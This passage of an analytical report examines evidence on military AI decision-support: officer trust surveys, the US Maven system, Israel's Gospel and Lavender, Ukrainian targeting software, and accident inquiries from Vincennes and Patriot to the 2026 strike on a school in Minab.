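| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +0.05 | +0.2 |

Lushenko describes these effects as changes in the probability of trust, but officers gave ratings, so the effects are easier to interpret as changes in the average rating. Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect. Officers trusted a system less if it caused more than 20 to 22 civilian deaths, even when it contributed a great deal to the mission.

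One officer was "willing to accept civilian casualties if it saves at least as many US soldiers". This differs from the proportionality test in IHL, which sets no fixed ratio between civilian deaths and soldiers saved.

Another officer wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from strike systems that had no human to hold accountable. The software in the earlier screening example would have nearly met that threshold, even though most of its flags were wrong.

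Average trust was highest for shared control, at 0.68, and lowest for full autonomy, at 0.59, with manual operation in between. More human control therefore did not always mean more trust, and officers seem to want the machine to do part of the work. Full autonomy reduced trust most clearly when the system carried out strikes.

Systems under international rules scored 0.67 and those under US rules 0.66, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but the data support a preference for some regulation over none more firmly than a preference for international rules.

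When Lushenko repeated a scenario at the end of the survey, respondents gave the same answer 87 per cent of the time, so the ratings are fairly stable, at least over a few minutes. Some of the randomly combined scenarios were odd, such as a communications relay that caused civilian casualties. Lushenko argues that these reflect the uncertainty of military planning, but an officer who finds a scenario absurd may not rate it seriously.

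It is less clear whether the results apply to decision support. Lushenko presents them as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the scenario never mentions advice to a commander, and an officer could easily have pictured an armed drone. He argues that senior officers probably judge AI by similar criteria at all levels of war because their job is to connect those levels. That is plausible for accuracy and civilian harm, but officers receiving advice on whether to escalate a crisis might care more about the quality of the AI's reasoning, which was not among the nine features. Lushenko suggests that researchers who doubt his assumption add scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

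### Approval without trust

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier summary of the same survey, emphasizes that service members question the merits of teaming up with machines. The averages reported in the later article are less negative. Most lie between 0.58 and 0.70, or about 3.3 to 3.8 on the five-point scale, where 3 is neutral. Only the highest level of civilian casualties pushed the average below neutral, to 0.47. These levels depend heavily on the scenarios, and a survey with more fully autonomous systems or more civilian casualties would have produced lower averages. The differences between features are therefore more informative than the overall level of trust.

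Lushenko (2023) reports in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can support the use of systems they do not trust, and calls this a serious problem. Lushenko discusses a possible cause with Sparrow and Henschke in a podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, saying that senior officers have absorbed military leaders' message that AI will change warfare and that the United States needs it to stay ahead.

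The distinction helps explain an apparent conflict between the Finnish and American results. Finnish officers often justified military AI by pointing out that adversaries, above all Russia, already use it. In the American experiment, trust in the system did not differ significantly according to whether China, Russia or a friendly country had also adopted it. An adversary's progress can be a reason to acquire a system, but it does not make the system more reliable. One American officer even saw such progress as a reason for caution, since China might also have developed countermeasures.

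Turunen and Keinonen go further and write that a small nation obviously cannot insist on moral superiority if it gives the adversary a significant advantage. Their survey shows how strongly military necessity shapes officers' views, but it cannot show that necessity justifies a particular use. They also did not ask officers whether they would keep a restriction that protected many civilians and only slightly reduced combat effectiveness.

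### Differences by rank and type of decision

*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) examines, among future officers, the common assumption that younger personnel trust AI more because they grew up with digital technology. Part of the paper concerns "minotaur" warfare, in which AI directs human soldiers, unlike the better-known "centaur" model, in which people direct machines.

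In the podcast, Lushenko says that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare". Their trust would then be similar to their current trust in AI used for strategic decisions. To show that training causes this trust, researchers would have to compare cadets who received the training with similar cadets who did not.

Many of the Finnish officers objected to software giving orders to soldiers in this way. The contrast could reflect rank, but the two groups also differ in nationality and answered different questions. Comparing ranks within one survey would give better evidence, and Lushenko found only limited differences between them at the war colleges. However, his sample was mostly experienced officers, so it is weak evidence about lieutenants. He also cites research suggesting that people born between 1997 and 2007 are sceptical of AI, contrary to the usual assumption about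 young people.

In the discussion between Lushenko and colleagues, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people who grow up with a technology may understand it better, but may also stop noticing faults that worried older people. He therefore advises against simply deferring to "digital natives".

In both countries, officers' attitudes to AI seem to depend on the type of decision. The Americans trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. In their comments, the Finnish officers were more comfortable with AI that analyses and plans than with AI that commands people. Neither survey asked officers to compare tactical, operational and strategic advice, so the results do not show at which level of war they would most readily accept decision support.

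Respondents' most consistent demand is for human involvement. Turunen and Keinonen compare their results with the American survey and with a 2019 study of Australian cadets' attitudes to autonomous weapons. They report that all three groups wanted people involved in decisions, and that trust rose as officers better understood how a system worked. They caution that the questions and groups were too different for a direct comparison. The groups may still disagree about practice, because "involved" can mean anything from approving each target to watching a screen.

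Lushenko also cites a study of senior British officers as a sign that his results may hold in other countries. The study's title refers to human augmentation, the broader subject of enhancing people's own abilities, so it supports conclusions about AI advice only indirectly.

### British interviews on command

Interviews let people raise subjects that a questionnaire leaves out. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) combines a literature review with interviews with British defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. It examines how AI could change battlefield command decisions, a topic closer to decision support than the general scenario in the American survey.

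The study identifies technical limits and legal accountability as difficulties, and both also concerned the Finnish officers. It adds the involvement of private companies and the way AI at the front turns more of war into data. The American experiment did not include private suppliers among its nine features, so its ratings could not show whether officers would trust a system less if they depended on a contractor to maintain it.

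According to the study, AI could make command more agile and give commanders a better view of events, but its integration is unlikely to progress steadily. AI would probably change how forces operate, how they set up command posts and how military personnel see their role. An officer asked only to rate a finished product would have little reason to mention such changes. Interviews are good for revealing these concerns but cannot establish how common they are among serving officers.

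### Stated trust and actual use

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. His survey measured something narrower, since officers rated hypothetical systems without having to use them. The earlier experiments with cadets showed that people's behaviour can differ from such ratings.

The survey also gave officers each system's precision and the number of civilian casualties it caused, which they would often not know in war. An officer with the brickworks file may know neither. The ratings therefore show that officers value accuracy and low civilian harm, but not whether they could recognise a system without these qualities.

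Rank and group pressure can widen the gap between officers' attitudes toward AI and their use of it. Lushenko notes that officers may have to adopt AI because policymakers and senior commanders order it, and that people sometimes trust a system because they see others using it. A conjoint experiment varies many features at once, which makes it harder for respondents to guess which answer would please the researcher. But it does not reproduce the pressure of a superior waiting for an answer, and Lushenko acknowledges that it leaves out stresses such as anxiety and lack of sleep.

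A high trust rating also doesn't show that people rely on a system only as much as its reliability warrants. In the discussion between Lushenko and colleagues, the philosopher Adam Henschke distinguishes whether people trust a system from whether it deserves their trust. An analyst who rates their trust in a vision model four out of five may rely on it sensibly by day but dangerously at night, which a single rating cannot show.

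Surveys can still reveal things that experiments on advice miss. The aircraft task could not have shown that some Finnish officers would let software command machines but not soldiers, because it offered no such choice. It also could not have shown how officers weigh civilian deaths against the lives of their own troops. Researchers can study this with a questionnaire by varying the numbers of civilian and troop deaths, which they cannot do in a real operation.

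Surveys also reach senior officers, who, Lushenko points out, influence how a military develops technology, trains people to use it and brings it into service. Their views may differ from those of the soldiers who use it, and Sparrow warns that plans can fail if commanders assume that younger users share their attitudes. An army planning to let software issue orders directly to platoons would benefit from first asking the platoons' officers whether they would accept such orders.

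## Systems in use in the United States, Israel and Ukraine

Observing a system in use can show what officers do with it during a war, which a questionnaire can't. But the available information is poor. Armed forces release few figures, companies publish those that help sell their products, and sources often speak to journalists anonymously. Much of the public record on the United States depends on one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who published the book *Project Maven* in 2026. Think tanks and broadcasters repeat her findings, so several accounts with the same number may share a single source.

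### Maven's start in drone video

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone footage with computer vision. Analysts could not keep up with the video. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson gives the example of five people who watched a screen all day and still missed a lot.

Project Maven's first algorithms went to Somalia, partly because a failure there would upset few people. In an interview by Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson says the software assessed each frame of video separately, so a label vanished whenever the software missed the object in the next frame. It also labelled everything in view. Analysts found the flickering labels distracting and soon stopped using the software.

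The project then sent someone who understood the analysts' work, and they began to adjust the display, deciding, for example, whether to mark a person with a box or with a blob that might hide a weapon on the shoulder. Eventually an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. This persuaded some sceptics, but one success does not show how often the software outperformed the analysts or how often it detected people who were not there.

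Google supplied early algorithms and began work on a map display, but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then built the display, which became the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses "Maven" for the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects, and "Maven Smart System" for the platform on which people see the results. Recognition rates therefore apply to the models, while claims about staffing and speed apply to the platform.

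In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the platform puts a yellow box around a possible target in live video. The user selects the target, compares available aircraft or guns by distance, fuel and time to strike, then orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

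Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, recalled that staff once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. These figures come from memory rather than measurement, and Cukor promoted the remedy. If they are roughly right, most of the gain comes from no longer copying data between systems, and a headquarters could achieve much of it with mediocre image recognition. CSIS says the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but cites no measurement of either.

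### From a poor first test to every US command

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work there, said the test showed "the art of the possible". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the test did not go especially well, but that by 2022 the system was central to how the corps chose and processed targets.

Manson dates the system's first real operational use to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The US European Command set up a targeting cell with people from the corps. The vision models were not adapted to snow or to the tanks they had to find, so staff gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the models overnight. They used the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as training data. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, the cloud computing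 alone cost $1 million a month.

The Americans passed what they found to the Ukrainians as "points of interest", a term meant to fall short of the legal definition of a target. The Ukrainians sometimes responded within seconds of the American find. At that speed, a point of interest serves much the same function as a target nomination.

In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran part of Maven, said that the programme had 20,000 active users. NATO bought a version the same year. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences, and in March the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own budget line.

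The current number of users is uncertain. CSIS infers about 80,000 in May 2026, based on 20,000 users a year earlier and a claim by Palantir, which makes the system, that the total doubles every six months. An excerpt from Manson's book published in March 2026 gives close to 25,000. These counts don't distinguish people who use the system for targeting from those who only look at a map.

### The claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000

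The best-known figure about Maven is that it let 20 people do work that had taken 2,000. The figure comes from an outside assessment of the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco credit the assessment to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and their own centre, CSET.

The assessment found that the corps's targeting cell in the exercises, with roughly 20 people, could match the performance of the cell that worked on urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members", according to a passage that CSIS quotes.

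The ratio of 2,000 people in the 2003 cell to 20 in the exercise cell measures staffing, not the quality of the software's judgement. It would be the same if the 2003 cell had identified 95% of targets correctly and the exercise cell only 80%. If both cells handled the same number of targets, each person in the exercise cell dealt with a hundred times as many, which raises the question of how carefully they could examine each one.

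The comparison has other weaknesses. It sets a war against an exercise, in which the enemy doesn't shoot at the headquarters or bribe its informants. Data links, sensors and digital maps also improved in the two decades between the two cells, and those improvements would have helped a force without AI. It is also unclear who should be counted. If the 2,000 include people who supplied the cell from elsewhere, a fair count for the exercise would include the engineers who maintain the platform and the people who label its training images.

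Other measures show much smaller gains. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya, citing The Economist, reports that O'Callaghan spoke of planning an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with one-tenth of the staff, a figure linked to a classified study. In 2024 a senior targeting officer told Manson that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. His own estimate would leave 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

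These ratios of 100, 10 and less than 3 can all be true because they measure different work. An officer's approval speeds up less than the staff work before it, as one would expect if approval requires thought.

### How well the models recognise objects

The most quoted recognition figures come from US military testing and date from 2024. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports them as about 60 per cent correct for Maven and 84 per cent for human analysts. The programme has since had two years to retrain or replace the models tested, so these figures show past performance.

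The figures are ambiguous even as a record of past performance, because 60 per cent could be the share of real tanks that the software found or the share of its "tank" labels that were right.

A single average also hides how performance varies with conditions. *Point, click, destroy* relays Manson's account that models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, snow and tanks with their turrets blown off caused similar problems. Analysts had predicted this kind of context shift from the way such models learn. Fixing it takes labour, since training one algorithm might require 10,000 accurately labelled images.

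No recognition rate for the 2026 models appears to be public. CSIS writes that performance has "improved dramatically" by all accounts, but those accounts contain no new test result. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war with Iran (Al-Monitor, 2026). Manson argues that a public debate needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is and isn't reliable, and that an assurance that a human always decides is no substitute for them.

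### Maven in the war with Iran

American officials acknowledged that Maven helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), an investigation with Airwars, identified a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, as the first civilian killed in strikes for which officials had acknowledged AI assistance. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved in the strikes. The command either kept no record of which strikes the software had influenced or did not consult its records.

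The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026 and involved far more targets. The published figures count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | Targets struck in the first 24 hours | US Central Command |
| More than 13,000 | Targets struck in the first 38 days | The White House |
| 300 to 500 a day | Targets struck, after three weeks | CSIS, an outside estimate |
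| From 1,000 to 5,000 a day | Targets the software can process, before and after it gained language models | Manson's reporting; an unnamed NGA official speaks of a fivefold gain |
| From days or hours to seconds | Time for some staff processes | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command |

The figures for targets struck do not show what Maven contributed. Manson says that the 1,000 strikes on the first day were not necessarily due to AI. An attacker chooses when a war begins and can spend months preparing the target list, so the number of strikes on the first day reflects preparation as much as speed. The average over all 38 days was lower, at about 340 a day (13,000 ÷ 38), and more of the later targets were presumably new.

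CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. The radio programme Fresh Air (2026) describes it as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" campaign of 2003. The two comparisons can't both be about strikes, because a force that hit more than 500 targets in a day in 2003 was not limited to 100 a day before Maven. The tenfold figure probably comes from claims about target processing, since Manson reports that computer vision raised the number of targets the system could handle each day from under 100 to about 1,000.

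GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which summarizes Manson's findings, makes clear that the rise from 1,000 to 5,000 also refers to capacity. US forces never came near 5,000 strikes a day in Iran. Aircraft, munitions and the supply of worthwhile targets must have kept the number lower. Extra capacity could still change decisions, for example by giving commanders a longer list of targets to choose from or putting staff under pressure to clear it.

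Human review may still be possible at these rates. At three minutes each, reviewing 5,000 files a day takes 250 hours, or about 31 people on eight-hour shifts, and reviewing 340 takes 17 hours. Much depends on how many reviewers a command assigns and what information they can see, and neither the Pentagon nor Central Command has published those details for Iran.

An army artillery targeter told Manson that he was sceptical at first but came round, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. GZERO Media does not report that he served in the Iran war. His account shows that the habit measured in experiments on automation bias can arise outside experiments, but not how common it is or how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. If nearly all were right, accepting them quickly would have been sensible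 until conditions changed.

#### What officials and independent observers add

Admiral Cooper wrote on 11 March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when. He named no system, but his command's spokesperson told Manson that the command's AI tools help to generate "points of interest". According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

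The strongest praise comes from Palantir, the seller. In Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, calls the campaign the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI and says AI made it much more productive. He does not compare the campaign with one fought without AI.

Independent observers mostly stress how little they know. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes Maven's exact use in Iran as unclear. Jon Bateman, who once worked in the Pentagon and studies AI professionally, told Manson that he was really not sure how the forces were using it. In July 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who have had direct access to Maven, still cited media reports for its role in the campaign. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that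 when tools become routine across a force, speed may come at the expense of human consideration.

The role of language models is especially unclear. Common Dreams cites a Washington Post report that Maven, which includes Anthropic's model Claude, helped commanders select the first 1,000 targets. Manson describes a more limited role for the language models, which speed up the steps before a decision but do not find targets in images. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told her that they can also search thousands of detections for patterns, interpret what an enemy intends and help develop courses of action. It matters which of these jobs the models did in Iran, because a mistake in a summary is easier to check than a mistake about intentions.

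A platform can also keep its name while the models in it change. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and told its own suppliers to remove Claude. Stanley later credited a version of xAI's Grok with helping to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. This is an official claim, and the figure again measures output. Officers used to one model will have to learn how its successor behaves, and good results with the old model are weak evidence that the new one will perform well.

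The first day's targets also included the school in Minab, which later investigations of mistaken strikes have to explain.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that resemble known military sites and recommends them to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Lavender compares men in Gaza with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and lists those who share enough characteristics. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted officers when a listed man had gone home. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from officers who spoke to journalists anonymously.

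Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, gave the best-known figure for Gospel. He said the directorate that uses it produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, whereas the military had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. NPR reported that about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in that 11-day war came from Gospel, or about 18 a day. Kohavi's figure therefore probably covers the whole directorate, which has hundreds of officers and soldiers. It also counts proposed targets, and he said the forces attacked half of them.

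An after-action report by an American think tank, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, found that Gospel's training data had plenty of examples of targets but few of sites that analysts had examined and rejected, because the military had discarded those examples. A model needs both, because if every building with a rooftop antenna in its data is a command post, it cannot learn that ordinary blocks of flats have antennas too. One of the institute's officers hoped that the military had since corrected this.

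#### Seconds of review and a 10 per cent error rate

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six intelligence officers, which they also shared with The Guardian. According to the officers, the Lavender system at one point listed as many as 37,000 men. The army approved its wide use after checking a sample of the list and finding it about 90 per cent accurate. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". The check reportedly did little more than confirm that the target was a man, so it would not catch a man the system had wrongly linked to Hamas.

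The 10 per cent error rate seems to be the share of listed men who were wrongly included. At that rate, the longest list would contain about 3,700 errors. But the figure comes from an internal check known only through anonymous officers, and it depends on how the checkers decided who was a militant. If they used the same phone records as the software, they could repeat its mistakes and count them as correct identifications.

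The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that military directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Part of this dispute is about words. A database that links men to armed groups becomes a list of suspects if officers treat it as one, so the army could be describing the tool accurately while the officers described how they used it. The dispute over review is factual, since staff under pressure can skip an independent examination that directives require. Records of how long each file stayed open and how often analysts rejected one would help settle the matter, but the army has not released them.

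#### The thresholds that commanders chose

Later reporting focused more on the limits that people set. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The six officers had already described similar allowances for junior militants, and two of them said the forces usually attacked these militants with unguided bombs that destroyed whole houses.

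The length of Lavender's list also depended on the chosen cut-off for resemblance. Suppose one cut-off produces 10,000 names, of which 90 per cent are right. If commanders wanted more targets and lowered it, they might add another 10,000 names, of which 70 per cent are right. The list would then contain 4,000 wrong names instead of 1,000, without any change to the software.

The number of civilian deaths a military accepts per strike can matter more than either error rate. If 100 strikes on family homes have a 10 per cent error rate, 10 of the targeted men are not militants. If each strike also kills three other people in the house, 300 bystanders die, even if every identification is correct. Common Dreams describes an AI-aided strike in October 2023 in which Israeli forces dropped several 2,000-pound bombs on the Jabalia refugee camp to kill one senior Hamas commander. At least 126 people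 died, 68 of them children.

The software was still partly responsible for the number of strikes. Commanders could apply a permissive rule to thousands of junior militants only because a system supplied thousands of names and addresses. Without that list, the same rule would have led to far fewer strikes.

Israeli military documents, a rarer source than anonymous testimony, have since shown how far the technique has spread. Haaretz reported in 2026 that the air force had fitted its Hermes drones with software called Server in the Sky, which detects and classifies targets on board and selects the headquarters or units that should receive the information. Forces used it over Gaza and Lebanon, and later over Iran. The documents confirm the software's purpose but do not show how often it is correct.

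### Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva

Ukraine's best-known systems grew out of the work of volunteers and programmers after Russia's first attack in 2014. They solve a simpler problem than Lavender does. In a war between armies with a front line, the difficulty is often getting a known enemy position to someone who can fire on it before the enemy moves. The three systems overlap, and units combine them in different ways.

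**Delta** is a shared digital map that soldiers open on a laptop, tablet or phone. Drone crews, scouts, sensors and allied intelligence add what they find, and other users see what their permissions allow. It also shows live drone video and lets units plan missions. A drone crew that sees trucks can mark their location so that a neighbouring brigade doesn't have to find them again.

**GIS Arta** links observers to guns. An observer enters a target's position, and the software searches for units that have the range, ammunition and time to fire. Reporters have compared it to a taxi app that sends the nearest suitable car. In 2022, reporters relying on its makers claimed that it cut the time between sighting and firing from about 20 minutes to one.

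**Kropyva** ("nettle") runs on the tablets of artillery and infantry units. It shows maps and the positions of friendly troops, passes targets between units, and calculates the direction and elevation a gun needs to hit a target. It works from stored maps, so a crew can keep using it when Russian jamming cuts the connection.

Matching targets to weapons requires comparing combinations, because the fastest battery for one target may be more useful against another. For example, a northern battery might be able to fire on a rocket launcher in two minutes or a brickworks in three, while a southern battery would need three minutes for the launcher and nine for the brickworks. If a program assigns the launcher to the northern battery because it is faster, the southern battery has to take the brickworks, and it takes nine minutes to bring both targets under fire. Swapping the assignments reduces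 this to three. A computer can compare such combinations for dozens of guns faster than a staff officer can.

None of this requires machine learning, because ballistics is physics and assigning guns is ordinary optimisation. Delta's clearest use of AI is a module called Avengers, which recognises vehicles in drone video. Ukraine's defence ministry has claimed that Avengers spots about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That figure counts detections, so it may include repeat sightings of the same vehicle and objects misidentified as vehicles. Public descriptions do not make clear whether GIS Arta uses any learned model. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that outsiders often cannot tell which technologies a military system contains.

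Ukrainian units kept using tools for shared maps and quick matching of guns to targets when they could have abandoned them, which is good evidence that these tools are useful to an army. It is much weaker evidence for the usefulness of AI recommendations. If someone mistakenly marks a brickworks as an ammunition store, the software will find a gun for it just as quickly as for a real one, but the error is in the observation rather than in an AI recommendation.

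### Missing ground truth and comparison groups

Field reports can establish that a force uses a system, roughly how many targets it handles and how some operators behave, but rarely whether the system's output was correct. Images taken after a strike can show that a building has collapsed, but not who or what was inside. If analysts assess the strike with the same sensors and assumptions that led to it, an error in the target file may carry over into the damage report.

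Errors of omission leave even less evidence. Nobody investigates an ammunition store that the software failed to flag unless it later explodes. Nobody reviewed the men whom Lavender left off its list, so the journalists' accounts provide no way to calculate how many militants it missed.

Investigated cases also give a poor estimate of the error rate, because people investigate the strikes that look wrong. Suppose a force makes 1,000 strikes, and outsiders investigate 50 of them and find that 20 hit the wrong target. The error rate among the investigated strikes is 40 per cent. Across all 1,000, it could be anywhere from 2 per cent, if the other 950 were all correct, to 97 per cent, if they were all wrong. More investigations of suspicious cases would raise the lower limit but provide little information about the rest. An estimate requires a random sample of all strikes, including those that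 caused no complaint.

Even if the error rate were known, it would not show whether the software had raised or lowered it, because wars have no comparison group. In Gaza, the Israeli military relied more on target-generating software in the same weeks that it relaxed its limits on civilian deaths. In Ukraine, shared maps spread at the same time as huge numbers of cheap drones. The campaign in Iran differed from the 2003 campaign in Iraq in its enemy, weapons and aims as well as its software. In each case, observers can see that the pace of strikes or the death toll changed, but they can't tell how much of the change was due to AI.

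A force could make such comparisons itself by recording which strikes used an AI recommendation, what the officer concluded before seeing it and what investigators later found. Central Command's answer about the 2024 strikes suggests that, at least then, it could not reliably tell which of its strikes had AI assistance.

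## Investigations of accidents and mistaken strikes

Accident investigators can question the crew and examine recordings that journalists never see, so they can often establish what a system displayed and how people responded. The two best-documented cases involve the rule-based air defence systems Aegis and Patriot. Their crews had to decide within minutes how far to trust the display, as users of an AI-DSS also must.

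### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), and compared the crew's statements with recordings from the ship's Aegis system.

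The crew knew that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. To identify the new aircraft, an operator queried its transponder, a device that answers a radio signal with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III codes. The recordings contain only a Mode III code from the airliner, which fits a civilian flight but does not rule out a fighter. But the operator reported a Mode II code that the crew associated with F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the operator had probably picked up a military aircraft at the airport, because he had left his equipment pointed at that area while the airliner flew on. Flight 655 had left late, and the operator also missed it in the timetable of civilian flights.

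From then on, most of the team treated the aircraft as an F-14. Someone warned the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial flight, and he acknowledged the warning. The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio calls. As it came closer, a crew member repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the recordings show it climbing steadily. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

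Fogarty attributed the false reports to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously fit new information to what they expect. He found that Aegis had worked as designed and wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after misreading correct data from the ship's Aegis system. The recordings show that Aegis measured the aircraft's position, height and speed correctly and received the right transponder code, but never labelled it as an airliner. Under the procedures in force, an aircraft coming from Iran counted as "unknown, assumed enemy" until the crew identified it. Kahn and colleagues, in their study of West Point cadets, cite the case as one in which a crew overrode the system's correct identification of an airliner. Because the crew did not reject a correct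 recommendation, the case is weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

The display made the mistake easier because the large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, an operator had to call up its altitude on a small display and compare it with earlier readings. Still, the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat, so the available data did not make the error unavoidable.

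### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews made the opposite mistake by following a system that was wrong. On 23 March, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence published its findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

Patriot classifies the objects it tracks by characteristics such as flight path and speed. As the Tornado descended, it met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the display showed a missile heading for the battery. The crew queried the object's transponder and got no reply. They then fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed against such a missile.

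The British investigators found several causes, and the classification was only one of them:

- **Criteria.** The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered many models from around the world and was much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
- **Training.** Crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, with little training in spotting false alarms.
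- **Communications.** The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture that could have shown a friendly aircraft.
- **Identification.** The Tornado's transponder had probably failed without its crew noticing, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode.

The investigators thought that if the battery had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led Patriot to reclassify it. The crew could not have known this, and waiting might have killed them if the object had been a missile.

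On 2 April, near Karbala, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigators concluded that the system had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the launchers were on standby when the false missile appeared, and that an officer ordered the battery to bring them to "ready". The officer meant to prepare for an attack, but the system was in automatic mode and fired without a decision from the crew once the launchers were available.

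The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the wider causes in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In the war, however, Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. With some 60 batteries operating, Patriot had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. If it had made one million judgements and been wrong only once in 100,000, it would still have produced ten false threats, more than the nine real missiles. The arithmetic is the same as in the screening example with 100,000 people. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

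### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

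The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg report based on unnamed officials, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The officials described an accumulation of smaller errors. The evidence is stronger for some kinds of error than for others.

#### Stale target data

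The evidence is strongest for outdated data. The American target file still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The school building had once been part of the naval compound, but satellite images show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website.

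The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Intelligence officers are expected to check old agency data against newer imagery, according to the same report in the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Iran's navy had not been among the agency's main priorities.

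American intelligence already had some of the missing information. Bloomberg reported that one analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. An officer who opened the target file years later would not have seen the note.

#### Failed human review

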